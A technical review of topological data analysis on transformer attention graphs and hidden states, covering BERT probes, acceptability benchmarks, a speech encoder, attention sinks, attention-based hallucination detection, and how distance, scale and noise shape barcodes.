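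### Probing one head at a time

Kushnareva and colleagues trained probes on single heads of frozen BERT to see which properties of language the topological features retain. They took the tasks from SentEval, which covers surface, syntactic and semantic properties. In one task, the probe sorts sentences into six classes by length, and in another, into seven classes by the depth of the syntax tree, which is the number of levels of nested phrases. For each head, they trained one probe on the head's activations and another on its topological features.

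With the original activations, sentence length can be read from most heads, especially in layers 1 to 8. With the topological features, it can be read in layer 1 and from fewer heads in layers 2, 4, 5 and 9 to 11. Switching to topological features also shifts the layers where tree depth can be read from 1–5 to 5–9, and sharply reduces accuracy on most of the semantic tasks.

Both sets of probes examine the same BERT and differ only in the form of their input, so the layers where a property appears depend on what the probe receives. Neither result on its own shows where BERT computes or uses tree depth, so the topological probes don't establish that BERT handles syntax in layers 5 to 9.

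The result for length is puzzling, because the number of H0 bars in any head should indicate the sentence's length. Perhaps padding tokens stayed in the graphs and gave all sentences the same number of vertices. That would fit the 128 − M formula for the H0 sum, which assumes 128 vertices for every text.

Much of the semantic information may be lost before any barcode is computed. Kushnareva and colleagues describe the original activations as the head's intermediate outputs, although the caption of their chart calls them attention weights. If the probes used the outputs, which draw on the value vectors, switching to the attention map would already remove much of that information.

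### Acceptability in three languages

Cherniavskii and colleagues applied the same features to acceptability, or whether a sentence is well formed. Their English dataset, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), contains example sentences from linguistics publications with the original authors' judgements. One unacceptable example is "Maryann should leaving". The Italian dataset, ItaCoLA, has a similar origin, and the Swedish one, DaLAJ, contains sentences written by language learners.

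The table gives Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), which are 0 for a classifier that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. The first score in each pair is for the development set and the second is for the test set, except for English. Both English scores come from development data, and the second is for sentences from publications absent from the training data.

| Language and input | Frozen BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
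|---|---|---|
| English, output vector | 0.037 / 0.082 | 0.580 / 0.536 |
| English, mean H0 bar length | 0.338 / 0.372 | 0.635 / 0.542 |
| English, all features | 0.420 / 0.420 | 0.725 / 0.565 |
| Italian, output vector | 0.032 / 0.140 | 0.351 / 0.382 |
| Italian, mean H0 bar length | 0.124 / 0.055 | 0.361 / 0.370 |
| Italian, all features | 0.478 / 0.352 | 0.597 / 0.424 |
| Swedish, output vector | 0.183 / 0.188 | 0.462 / 0.500 |
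| Swedish, mean H0 bar length | 0.387 / 0.169 | 0.542 / 0.375 |
| Swedish, all features | 0.243 / 0.289 | 0.442 / 0.478 |

The gains are largest for frozen models. The English BERT's output vector is almost useless for this task, but features of its attention maps reach 0.42 on both sets. BERT's attention therefore contains information about grammar from pretraining alone.

For fine-tuned models, the gain from adding topological features depends heavily on the dataset. Cherniavskii and colleagues highlight an improvement of up to 0.24, which comes from the Italian development set. The gain is 0.04 on the Italian test set and 0.03 on the second English set, and in Swedish the features do slightly worse than BERT itself. The second English set has only 516 sentences. *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* re-examines 497 of them and reports a 95% interval of 0.46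 to 0.62 for a fine-tuned BERT, so a gain of 0.03 could easily be chance.

Cherniavskii and colleagues suggest that the topological features miss errors in word choice and word formation, which are common in the Swedish data. That would make sense, since an attention map doesn't contain the words themselves.

### Comparing two sentences in the same head

The classifiers above were trained on thousands of labelled sentences. In a second experiment, Cherniavskii and colleagues used the graphs from a frozen model to choose directly between two sentences. The sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one point of grammar). For example, "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" is acceptable and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" is not. BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena.

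Their first rule uses one head and selects the sentence with the smaller mean H0 bar length. Their second rule uses representation topology divergence (RTD), which compares two graphs whose vertices correspond one to one. They illustrate it with "Cheryl had trained Tara" and the unacceptable "Cheryl had murmured Tara". Graph a represents the first sentence and graph b the second, with "trained" matched to "murmured" and every other token matched to itself.

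At each threshold, the shared graph contains only the edges present in both a and b. In the example head, an edge linking "murmured" to a group of four tokens ("Tara", the full stop and BERT's two marker tokens) appears in b at a distance of 0.47. Graph a still lacks this edge, so the two groups remain separate in the shared graph and a feature is born. At 0.65, the edge also appears in a, the groups merge in the shared graph, and the feature dies after a lifetime of 0.18. RTD(a, b) is the sum of the lifetimes of all these features. It measures how much earlier connections form in b than in a, so swapping the graphs usually changes the value. The second rule selects sentence a if RTD(a, b) is smaller than RTD(b, a).

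The two rules turn out to be nearly the same. Let S with a subscript denote the sum of the finite H0 bar lengths of a graph, with S_ab for the shared graph, in which each edge has the larger of its two distances. At any threshold, the number of living features that come from components is β0 of the shared graph minus β0 of b. Adding this up over all thresholds gives

$$\mathrm{RTD}(a,b) = S_{ab} - S_b + L(a,b)$$

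The term L(a, b) appears because the formal definition computes an H1 barcode on a complex with two copies of every token, and loops in b can add bars to that barcode. S_ab cancels when the rule compares RTD(a, b) with RTD(b, a). Apart from the loop terms, the rule therefore selects the sentence with the smaller H0 sum, which is equivalent to the first rule when the sentences have equal length.

The results agree with this calculation. With BERT's best single head, both rules are correct on 75.4% of pairs, and their scores on each of the 12 phenomena differ by at most 0.2 points. RTD took 15.7 hours on BLiMP, and the mean bar length took 2.4 hours.

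### How the choice of heads affects the result

The table shows accuracy on BLiMP, in per cent, for BERT and RoBERTa, a later encoder with the same basic design. The first and last columns give the accuracy of a majority vote among several heads.

| Model and rule | All 144 heads | Best single head | Best head for each phenomenon | Best group of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, mean H0 | 64.8 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
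| BERT, RTD | 65.3 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 85.8 |
| RoBERTa, mean H0 | 74.3 | 81.9 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa, RTD | 74.3 | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.9 |

Human annotators reach 88.6%. A standard method, which hides each word in turn and checks how well the model predicts it, reaches 84.2% with BERT and 85.4% with RoBERTa. The best groups of heads do better than this, but a vote of all heads does far worse, so the result depends on which heads are selected.

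Cherniavskii and colleagues selected the heads using up to 100 extra pairs of each type, which they generated with public scripts and made sure did not overlap with BLiMP. This procedure is sound, but the extra pairs are of the same 67 types as the test pairs, so the selected heads might do less well on ordinary sentences. The published figures are also the highest of five runs, which slightly favours the method and makes the 0.3-point lead over human annotators hard to interpret. Cherniavskii and colleagues acknowledge that the standard method needs no labelled pairs.

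The selected heads provide little evidence that each phenomenon has a fixed place in the network. For quantifiers, the best head is in layer 3 of BERT but layer 11 of RoBERTa (layers are numbered 0 to 11). For island effects, which are limits on moving question words out of certain clauses, it is in layer 9 or 11 of BERT, depending on the rule, but layer 3 of RoBERTa. For irregular word forms in RoBERTa, the best head is in layer 9 under one rule and layer 2 under the other, and both heads score 95.9%. Several heads can evidently separate the same pairs, so a head's selection does not show that it is uniquely tied to the phenomenon. The same head can also be the best for several phenomena, as head 0 in layer 8 of BERT is for argument structure, for subject–verb agreement, and for control and raising, which concern the unstated subjects of infinitives.

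### Russian and English

In a follow-up study, *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023) compared English with Russian, using CoLA and its Russian counterpart RuCoLA. They added two features of the undirected graph. One is whether the graph is chordal, meaning that every cycle of more than three edges has a shortcut across it. The other is the matching number, the largest number of edges that can be chosen without any two sharing a token. They hoped these features would reflect syntactic units such as a subject, verb and object.

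The table gives MCC for fine-tuned models and for classifiers that use the extended set of features from the same models.

| Model | In-domain, model | In-domain, features | Out-of-domain, model | Out-of-domain, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian BERT | 0.420 | 0.478 | 0.438 | 0.440 |
| Russian RoBERTa | 0.530 | 0.594 | 0.530 | 0.558 |
| English BERT | 0.634 | 0.726 | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| English RoBERTa | 0.692 | 0.695 | 0.637 | 0.604 |

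Proskurina and colleagues chose their classifier settings to maximise the score on the in-domain development set, so the in-domain scores are optimistic. The largest in-domain gain, 0.092 for English BERT, becomes a loss of 0.005 on the out-of-domain development set. On CoLA's hidden out-of-domain test set, the features score 0.469 for English BERT, where the model itself scores 0.509, and 0.616 for English RoBERTa, where the model scores 0.608. Only Russian RoBERTa shows a clear gain on out-of-domain development data, but on the Russian test set the features do no better than the model. Frozen models again benefit much more, with English BERT rising from 0.124 to 0.369 out of domain.

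Proskurina and colleagues also report that the classifier catches more errors with these features. For Russian BERT, it detects 77% of syntactic violations, up from 56%, and 54% of morphological violations, up from 20%. But it accepts 81% of acceptable sentences, down from 92%. A classifier that simply rejects more sentences would show the same pattern, so these figures alone do not establish greater sensitivity to grammar.

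In both languages, the attention graphs of unacceptable sentences tend to have more components at the lowest and highest thresholds, because their attention weights are more even. In acceptable sentences, attention tends to concentrate on one token, usually the main verb. Kushnareva and colleagues found that machine texts differ from human texts in a similar way. Both findings suggest that unusual text produces more even attention, which simple statistics might also detect.

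### Why the last layers seem important

Several of these studies found that heads in the higher layers matter most for judging acceptability. Cherniavskii and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the features of a fine-tuned BERT to 100 combinations, then estimated each one's effect on the classifier's decisions. The most influential combination, by a factor of five, consisted mainly of edge counts, component counts and average vertex degrees (the number of edges per token) from heads in the last layer. Proskurina and colleagues mapped their classifier's weights back to the heads and found that the most useful English features were mostly in the last two layers, while the useful Russian features began at layer 6.

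These results come from models fine-tuned to judge acceptability. Proskurina and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the features mainly in the last four layers of the English models, while in the Russian models the changes grew steadily from the bottom layer up. Cherniavskii and colleagues also note that fine-tuning affects the last layer most. The useful features are thus concentrated roughly where fine-tuning changed attention most. A classifier may therefore pick out these heads because training has made their attention depend on the label, and not because they store BERT's original knowledge of grammar. Results from frozen models support this explanation, since the BERT heads selected for BLiMP come from all parts of the network, although the RoBERTa heads are mostly in the middle and higher layers.

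Results on sentiment also support this explanation. In *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya fine-tuned BERT separately for acceptability, movie reviews and spam, then classified texts using only the numbers of components (β0) and loops (β1) in the attention graphs. Their classifier reached an MCC of 0.812 on whether a review is positive, close to BERT's 0.833. Sentiment is a question of meaning, and the probes on frozen BERT had missed most semantic properties. The counts presumably work after fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model attends differently to positive and negative reviews.

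In the same study, Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya examined how widely the information is spread. They ranked the heads on the training data and measured the result on other data, so the selection did not use the test labels.

| Heads used | Acceptability (test) | Movie reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 0.508 | 0.812 | 0.950 |
| Best 12 | 0.463 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| Best 3 | 0.456 | 0.799 | 0.809 |
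| Best 1 | 0.385 | 0.735 | 0.606 |
| Fine-tuned BERT itself | 0.492 | 0.833 | 0.941 |

One attention head is enough for much of the sentiment task, but spam detection requires many. The ranking of heads is similar on training and test data but differs between tasks. The ranking is therefore stable for a given fine-tuned model and task, so it is useful for choosing features.

Perez and Reinauer repeated this work with persistence images and a different way of rating heads. They cut the number of heads from 144 to as few as ten without loss of accuracy. In most of the heads they kept, tokens mainly attend to the separator, the marker at the end of a sentence. Under an earlier hypothesis, heads attend to the separator when they have nothing relevant to do, so this pattern is weaker evidence of syntax than links between a verb and its object would be. These heads can still help a classifier.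 If tokens attend less to the separator whenever a sentence contains something unusual, the head's graph changes with acceptability without representing any grammatical relation.

Classifier weights are also weak evidence of what a head does, because many heads produce correlated features and a linear classifier can divide the weight among them in different ways with almost the same predictions. Proskurina and colleagues give examples in which head 5 in layer 9 of Russian BERT is the most important head for both a morphological error and a syntactic error. In both cases the feature is a count of cycles, at different thresholds. These examples show which feature most influenced the classifier's decision. To show that BERT relies on the head for grammar, researchers would have to disable it inside the model and check whether grammatical judgements suffer more than other abilities. The pruning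 experiments described here remove heads only from the input to the topological classifier and leave BERT intact.

### Heads in a speech model

In *Topological Data Analysis for Speech Processing*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) extended the method to HuBERT, an audio encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads. They kept the model frozen and computed six numbers per head. Four are simple statistics, such as the mean of a diagonal, and two are mean H0 bar lengths. The first H0 feature uses the usual attention graph. The second treats each row of the attention map as a point, so two moments of speech are close if their rows are similar.

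The table gives accuracy for recognizing emotions and spoken digits, where higher is better. For detecting synthetic speech and verifying speakers, it gives the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally likely), where lower is better. All figures are percentages.

| Input | Emotions (IEMOCAP) | Emotions (CREMA-D) | Synthetic speech | Speaker verification | Digits |
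|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of HuBERT | 64.9 | 71.0 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 99.3 |
| Hidden states of all layers, averaged over time | 69.4 | 76.3 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 97.7 |
| Attention features | 69.7 | 79.2 | 2.1 | 30.3 | 98.7 |
| Attention and other features | 70.0 | 80.2 | 1.9 | 26.4 | 99.6 |

Tulchinskii and colleagues emphasise the nine-point gain on CREMA-D, which contains clips of actors expressing six emotions. More than half of the gain comes from using all the layers, since the averaged hidden states already score five points higher than the last layer. The features perform badly at speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker. The attention features combine simple statistics with H0, and the study gives no separate scores for the two, so the gain on emotions may not come from topology.

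They also looked for heads in which the mean H0 bar length alone separates two sources of speech. For every synthetic voice, several heads separated it well from human speech, mostly in the middle and top layers. The error rate of the best head ranged from 0.03% for one synthetic voice to 36.5% for another. For every pair of human speakers, at least one head also separated the two, though less sharply. No head separated men from women well.

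Selection is a more serious problem here than in the BLiMP experiment. Tulchinskii and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by how well they separated a set of samples, and they describe no second set for checking the best heads. Chance alone is unlikely to produce an error rate of 0.03%, but it may well contribute to the weaker separations, especially since they searched for the best head again for each pair of speakers.

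When the vertices are moments of speech, H0 records the order in which they merge. In head 4 of layer 2, for a recording of "I know it", moments within the same speech sound merge first, then the sounds join to form the phrase, and the silences attach last. Tulchinskii and colleagues report the same order in many recordings for certain heads. The known timing of the sounds provides an independent check on these merges, so this reading does not depend on classifier weights.

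## Attention topology in generative models

Models that generate text, such as GPT and Llama, mask out later tokens when they compute attention. Many of their heads also attend heavily to the first token, making it an "attention sink". Both change what a barcode can measure. The mask makes some of the features designed for BERT useless, and a strong enough sink removes every loop from the clique complex.

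### What the mask changes

The causal mask sets every entry above the diagonal of the attention map to zero, so symmetrising by the maximum keeps every weight between two different tokens. If the tokens stay numbered, the resulting graph determines the whole map, because the later token of each pair is always the one that attends, and each diagonal entry is 1 minus the sum of the other entries in its row.

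Causal masking removes a problem found in encoders, where different attention maps can produce the same graph after the weights in the two directions between each pair of tokens are averaged. AlMarri's example moves attention around a ring of tokens, which a causal mask prevents because it would require weight above the diagonal. The remaining information loss occurs when the graph is converted to a barcode, which ignores how the tokens are numbered.

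Under a causal mask, symmetrising attention by averaging instead of taking the maximum halves every weight, which turns a distance d into (1 + d)/2. The edges still enter in the same order, so the spanning tree is the same, but the H1 bars are half as long. The minimum and the product are zero for every pair of tokens, so all distances equal 1 and the barcode depends only on the number of tokens.

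In generative models, some of the directed features that Kushnareva and colleagues used for BERT become constant too. All attention arrows point backwards in the text, so there are no directed cycles between tokens, and each token is its own strongly connected component. No arrow can match the pattern in which each token attends to the next, so the distance to that pattern is always 1.

The mask also affects bar lengths, because early tokens can attend to fewer tokens. In BERT, evenly spread attention produces finite H0 bars of equal length. In a masked model with even attention, token k gives weight 1/k to each token it can attend to, and the bars have lengths 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 1 − 1/n for n tokens. A varied barcode in a generative model can therefore come from the mask alone.

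### How a sink removes loops

If the first token is joined to every other token at some threshold, adding it to any group of mutually joined tokens gives a larger group that is also mutually joined, so the clique complex fills in that group too. A complex with this property is called a cone, and the first token is its apex.

A cone is connected, and all its loops and cavities are filled, so β0 = 1 and β1 = β2 = 0. Each edge of a loop that avoids the apex forms a solid triangle with the apex, and together these triangles fill the loop. If a loop passes through the apex, the triangles over its remaining edges fill it. Solid tetrahedra fill cavities in the same way.

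Raising the distance threshold further cannot reopen a hole, because the apex remains joined to everything. If sᵢ is the weight that token i puts on the first token, the complex is a cone from the distance at which the weakest of these links enters, so

$$\text{end of every } H_1 \text{ bar} \;\le\; 1-\min_{i\ge 2}s_i$$

A stronger result holds if every later token puts more than half of its attention on the first token. Every edge to the first token then enters before any other edge, since the others have weights below one half. These first edges form a star, which has no loops, and the complex is already a cone when the next edge enters. The H1 barcode is therefore empty, and the n − 1 finite H0 bars have lengths 1 − s₂, …, 1 − sₙ.

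For such a head, topology reduces to one column of the attention map. The sum of the H0 bars is the total attention that the later tokens do not put on the first one. Consider this map:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.7&0.3&0&0\\0.6&0.3&0.1&0\\0.6&0.1&0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The H0 bars have lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and there is no H1 bar. If token 4's weight of 0.2 moves from token 3 to token 2, the barcode stays the same, although the head now uses different information.

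Loops return when a token puts little weight on the sink. Suppose token 4 instead puts 0.05 on the first token, 0.45 on token 2 and 0.40 on token 3, while token 3 reduces its weight on token 2 to 0.1 and keeps 0.3 on itself. The links 1–2, 2–4, 4–3 and 3–1 now form a ring that closes at a distance of 0.6 and is filled at 0.9, when the link between tokens 2 and 3 appears. In general, if just one token is not linked to the sink and it has at least one neighbour, β1 is the number of separate groups among its neighbours, minus one.

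An absence of H1 features can therefore reflect a strong sink, even if the rest of the attention is elaborate. A fall in β1 from one layer to the next may likewise mean that the sink has become stronger. In the plain graph, triangles are not filled in, so when the first token is joined to every other token, β1 equals the number of edges that do not touch the first token. This number can be in the hundreds for a head that has no loops once its triangles are filled in.

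One remedy is to delete the first token and rescale the remaining weights before building the graph. This reveals structure that the sink hides, but it can also magnify trivial differences. If a token puts 0.98 of its attention on the sink, rescaling multiplies its other weights by 50. Reporting the sink weight alongside the rescaled barcode would let readers judge whether a loop involves a meaningful amount of attention.

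### Measuring how an answer attaches to its prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model should then base its answer on these documents, and statements they do not support are called hallucinations. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues propose TOHA, a detector that measures the divergence between the prompt and response parts of an attention graph.

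The divergence can be defined through a minimum spanning forest. Let P be the tokens of the prompt and R those of the response. The forest F is the cheapest set of edges that connects every response token to some prompt token, either directly or through other response tokens. Links within the prompt cost nothing. With w as the weight of an edge after symmetrisation,

$$D(R,P)=\min_F\sum_{(i,j)\in F}(1-w_{ij})$$

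Setting all distances within the prompt to zero and adding up the lengths of the H0 bars gives the same number. The forest has one edge for each response token, so D tends to grow with the length of the response. Dividing D by the number of response tokens gives the average edge weight.

For example, suppose the first token of a two-token response puts 0.5 of its attention on a prompt token, and the second puts 0.6 on the first. Each link's length is one minus its attention, so if all other links are weaker, the forest uses these two and D = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If the first token instead puts only 0.1 on a prompt token and the rest on itself, and the second has no stronger link to the prompt, the first token's link to the prompt has length 0.9 and D rises to 1.3.

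The second token can be well attached even if it puts little attention on the prompt, so D, unlike the simple share of attention on the prompt, allows for reasoning that builds on earlier parts of the answer. But an answer can also start from the prompt and drift away from it while keeping a low D, if each token is strongly linked to the one before. No score based on attention alone can show whether the model reported a passage correctly after attending to it.

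The attention sink creates another difficulty because it is the first token, which belongs to the prompt. If every response token puts more than half of its attention on the sink, the minimum spanning forest links each response token directly to it. The average divergence is then one minus the average sink weight. A high divergence in such a head means that the answer relies less on the sink, but not necessarily less on the documents. Researchers can check this by excluding the first token from P and R and measuring how much of the separation remains.

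Bazarova and colleagues find that higher divergence in specific heads is associated with unfaithful answers, regardless of the dataset. They compare each head's average scores on hallucinated and grounded answers to find the heads that best separate the two. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same heads give higher scores to hallucinated answers in both RAGTruth QA, which contains answers based on retrieved passages, and CoQA, which contains conversational questions about a text. A small set of reusable heads would be valuable because labels for natural hallucinations are scarce and detectors trained on many labelled examples often transfer poorly between datasets.

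Agreement between datasets matters because, with 1,024 heads in Mistral, some could be selected by chance. If a head's divergence were unrelated to accuracy, the difference between its averages for 25 hallucinated and 25 grounded answers would have a standard error of 0.28 standard deviations. Across 1,024 independent heads, the largest difference would typically be about 0.9 standard deviations by chance. Real heads are correlated, which reduces this figure. Finding the same heads in a second dataset is good evidence against chance. However, both datasets involve questions about a supplied text, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other tasks.

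TOHA computes its score from the graph of one head at a time. *HalluZig* (2026) instead uses zigzag persistence to follow how attention graphs change from layer to layer.

### Heads as points

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* instead measures how similar the heads are to one another. Its appendix treats each head's flattened attention map as a point and uses the Euclidean distances between the points. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer, so the 15 layers used give 480 points. This method needs no symmetrisation, and it keeps two heads with opposite directions of attention distinct.

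The appendix compares questions about real facts with questions about invented people, events and treaties. It calls the sum of the H0 lifetimes "fragmentation" and gives these averages:

| Question type | Fragmentation | H1 lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| True but implausible facts | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Plausible inventions | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Obvious inventions | 12.4 | 0.3 |

The heads are more spread out for invented subjects, and their loops are shorter or fewer. The paper interprets loops as circular attention and coherent reasoning paths. But each point is a head, so a loop means that the attention maps change gradually across a series of heads and return to something like the first. It does not show a circle of attention among tokens, which the causal mask rules out.

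The last column probably gives the total lifetime of all loops in a response, as the paper's formula for "coherence" does, although its heading suggests the average length of a loop's bar. An average of 4.7 is impossible for common facts, where the fragmentation is 2.3. Fragmentation is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, which contains a path between any two points, so no two points can be farther apart than the fragmentation. At that distance all the points are joined to one another and no loop remains, so every H1 bar must be shorter than the fragmentation.

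Even on that reading, the values are surprisingly small. A fragmentation of 2.3 means that no two of the 480 heads are more than 2.3 apart. For a text of 20 tokens, a head that attends only to the first token and one that attends only to the previous token would be 6 apart. The appendix mentions no rescaling, so either the late heads are much more alike than these two or the description is missing a step.

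Text length and a weaker attention sink can be partly ruled out as explanations for the contrast, because both would tend to lengthen H0 and H1 bars together, whereas the table shows one total rising and the other falling. Longer texts have larger maps and tend to put more distance between heads. The paper notes that fabricated answers tend to be wordier, and it balances length between correct and incorrect answers within each question type but not between types. A weaker sink would also increase the distances between heads. If every head puts the same share s of its attention on the first token and divides the rest in its own way, all distances are proportional to 1 − s.

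The groups still differ in their questions as well as their accuracy, and a model may process an unfamiliar name differently even if it correctly declines to answer. The table sorts responses by question type, so it groups such refusals with the fabrications. A more informative comparison would use only questions about invented subjects and contrast refusals with fabrications. The appendix also gives no sample size, spread or significance test for the topological results, although the main experiment covers 800 responses from four models. The paper calls the topological analysis "not load-bearing" and relies instead on the entropy of the model's next-token predictions.

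### Changing the input

When barcodes differ between groups of different questions, the difference can have many causes. Comparing the barcodes of a single text before and after changing a few words leaves fewer possible causes. In *Using Topological Data Analysis to Characterize the Layers of Language Models*, Tang, Liu and colleagues apply this approach to synonym substitutions that can mislead a model. They examine the attention maps of small encoder models layer by layer, because earlier analyses looked only at how such changes affect the output.

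Replacing a word with a rare synonym can change the attention graph whether or not it misleads the model, because the synonym may split into several tokens where the original word was one. The extra tokens add vertices, which add H0 bars and make more loops and cavities possible. A cavity (an H2 feature) needs at least six vertices, arranged like the corners of an octahedron, while a loop needs only four. Short texts therefore allow few cavities, and a few extra tokens can matter. The fairest control is a substitution of the same size and token count that leaves the model's answer unchanged.

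Generative models allow an additional check. If the altered word begins at token k, the causal mask keeps attention among the first k − 1 tokens exactly the same in every layer, so any change in the barcode must involve token k or a later one. In an encoder, every token can attend to the altered word, so the whole map can change.

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* studies altered inputs through point clouds of internal activations instead of attention graphs. It reports "topological compression", in which fewer, larger features replace many small ones. The effect appears early in the network, separates normal from adversarial conditions across layers, and occurs in different architectures. This consistency makes the barcode a promising detector, but the barcode does not show how the inputs change the model's behaviour.

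Early layers are close to the input, so a difference there may only reflect the difference between the texts. Residual connections carry that difference forward, so finding it in 20 later layers does not provide 20 independent confirmations. Comparing adversarial inputs that succeed with similar ones that fail would help distinguish differences caused by the altered text from those related to the attack's success. If both groups produce the same compression, compression alone cannot explain why some attacks succeed.

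A barcode cannot fully determine what a head does. In the four-token example with a strong sink, moving attention from token 3 to token 2 left the barcode unchanged, but it would change the head's output if the two tokens had different value vectors. Conversely, moving attention between two tokens with identical value vectors can change the barcode but has no effect on the output.

Testing whether topology matters for behaviour therefore requires intervening inside the model. Researchers could make two equal-sized changes to a head's attention weights, one that removes a loop and one that leaves the barcode unchanged. If removing loops consistently had a larger effect on the model's answer, across many texts and with the sink weight held fixed, that would be evidence that loops help explain the behaviour.

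## The topology of hidden states, one layer at a time

Before computing a barcode of hidden states, a researcher must decide which vectors to treat as points, how to measure distance between them, and whether to rescale the points at each layer. Any of these decisions can create or hide a trend across layers.

### Choosing the points

If every prompt ends with the same token, such as the marker that closes a user's message in a chat model, this shared format makes the cloud of last-token points expand in the early layers, whatever the prompts are about. Models like Llama add no position information to their input vectors, so all the points coincide before the first layer. Attention then moves them apart because the earlier parts of the prompts differ. In a single text, repeated words coincide at the start for the same reason.

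In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of points matters. They fine-tuned models towards different goals and found that the barcodes of last-token clouds differed between goals. When they used the last 16 tokens of each prompt instead, most of the difference disappeared.

A point can also be a neuron, meaning one coordinate of the hidden state. In one analysis, *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* plots each neuron's activation in one layer against its activation in the next. Most neurons lie near the diagonal because their activation barely changes, so loops come from neurons that change a lot. The amount of H1 persistence differed between normal and adversarial inputs. This difference vanished when the researchers randomly permuted the neurons, so it depends on following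 the same neuron from layer to layer.

### Distance and scale

Residual connections add to the hidden state at every layer, so its vectors can grow longer with depth. The four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) form a square that illustrates how this growth affects a barcode. The table compares them with the same points moved ten times farther from the origin, and with the original points after adding a third coordinate of 10 to each. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

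| Cloud | Euclidean H0 bars | Euclidean H1 bar | Cosine H0 bars | Cosine H1 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original square | 1.41 | 1.41 to 2.00 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Ten times larger | 14.1 | 14.1 to 20.0 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Shared coordinate of 10 added | 1.41 | 1.41 to 2.00 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 to 0.0198 |

All three clouds are squares. With Euclidean distance, making the vectors ten times longer makes every bar ten times longer. At a fixed threshold of 1.5, a researcher would count one component with a loop in the original cloud but four separate points in the larger one. With cosine distance, lengthening the vectors doesn't change the bars, but adding the same component to all the vectors shortens every bar by a factor of 101. Switching to cosine distance therefore removes the dependence on vector length but makes the bars depend on where the origin lies.

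Subtracting the cloud's mean before computing cosines removes the effect of a shared component. For Euclidean distance, dividing by the median distance in each layer removes the effect of uniform growth. Some summaries, such as the number of bars, their entropy, and the ratio of a bar's death to its birth, don't need this correction. But a change in the cloud's size may be informative, so it's best to report it separately.

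*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a visualisation tool for classifiers, uses cosine distance by default. Athreya and Rosen argue that embeddings carry meaning mainly in their direction, and that in high dimensions Euclidean distances become nearly equal while cosine distances remain informative. The claim about high dimensions is doubtful. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so edges appear in the same order under either distance. Cosine distances also bunch together in high dimensions. Between random vectors with 768 coordinates, nearly all lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

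Another option is to link each point to its nearest neighbours and count the steps along the shortest path between two points. Uniform growth doesn't change which points are nearest neighbours, so it leaves these distances unchanged. But a single wrong link can create a shortcut across a loop.

### Why noise hides loops in high dimensions

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed points on a circle of radius 1 in 50-dimensional space and added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25 to every coordinate. The circle was then no longer a clear outlier among the H1 bars of the Euclidean barcode.

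The reason is that noise adds to the distance between two points in every dimension. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the clean positions in d dimensions, the expected squared distance between the noisy points is

$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+2d\sigma^2$$

In two dimensions, the noise term is 0.25, so typical distances range from 0.5 for close neighbours to about 2.1 for opposite points. In 50 dimensions, the noise term is 6.25 and the range is only 2.5 to 3.2. All the points are far apart, so the loop forms late. It fills in soon afterwards because the distances across the circle are barely larger than those along it.

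This is consistent with the stability theorem, which limits how much a barcode can change based on how far the points move. Each coordinate shifts only a little, but the 50 shifts together move a typical point by about 1.8, nearly the diameter of the circle.

Damrich and colleagues found that nearest neighbours still contain information about the circle when the distances themselves have become too similar. They link each point to its k nearest neighbours and compute spectral distances, which depend on random walks along the links. Diffusion distance compares where two walkers starting from different points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. Effective resistance is based on the average number of steps a walker takes to go from one point to the other and back, divided by the sum of all the points' link counts.

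Both distances take every path into account. Two points joined only by a single link have an effective resistance of 1. Two points joined only by ten separate two-step paths have an effective resistance of 0.2, even though the shortest path between them is longer. In a test with 1,000 points on a noisy circle, adding ten random links badly distorted the shortest-path distances but had little effect on effective resistance. In large graphs, effective resistance mostly depends on how many links each point has, so Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version.

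This repair works only if a point's nearest neighbours reflect the underlying shape. With the same noise in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between two points varies randomly by about 11, while the circle contributes at most 4, so nearest neighbours would reveal little about the circle. Damrich and colleagues tested their method on artificial shapes and on gene activity in single cells, where biologists know which cycle to look for. Researchers who study transformers rarely know the true shape in advance, so it is harder for them to tell whether a spectral distance has removed noise or real variation.

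### Sample size and outlying coordinates

Adding points fills gaps and shortens the H0 bars. On a circle, doubling the number of evenly spaced points roughly halves the bars' length. In a cloud that varies in ten directions, doubling the sample shortens them by only about 7%. Barcodes from different layers can therefore be compared only if they use the same number of points, and even then the effect of sample size varies with the cloud's intrinsic dimension.

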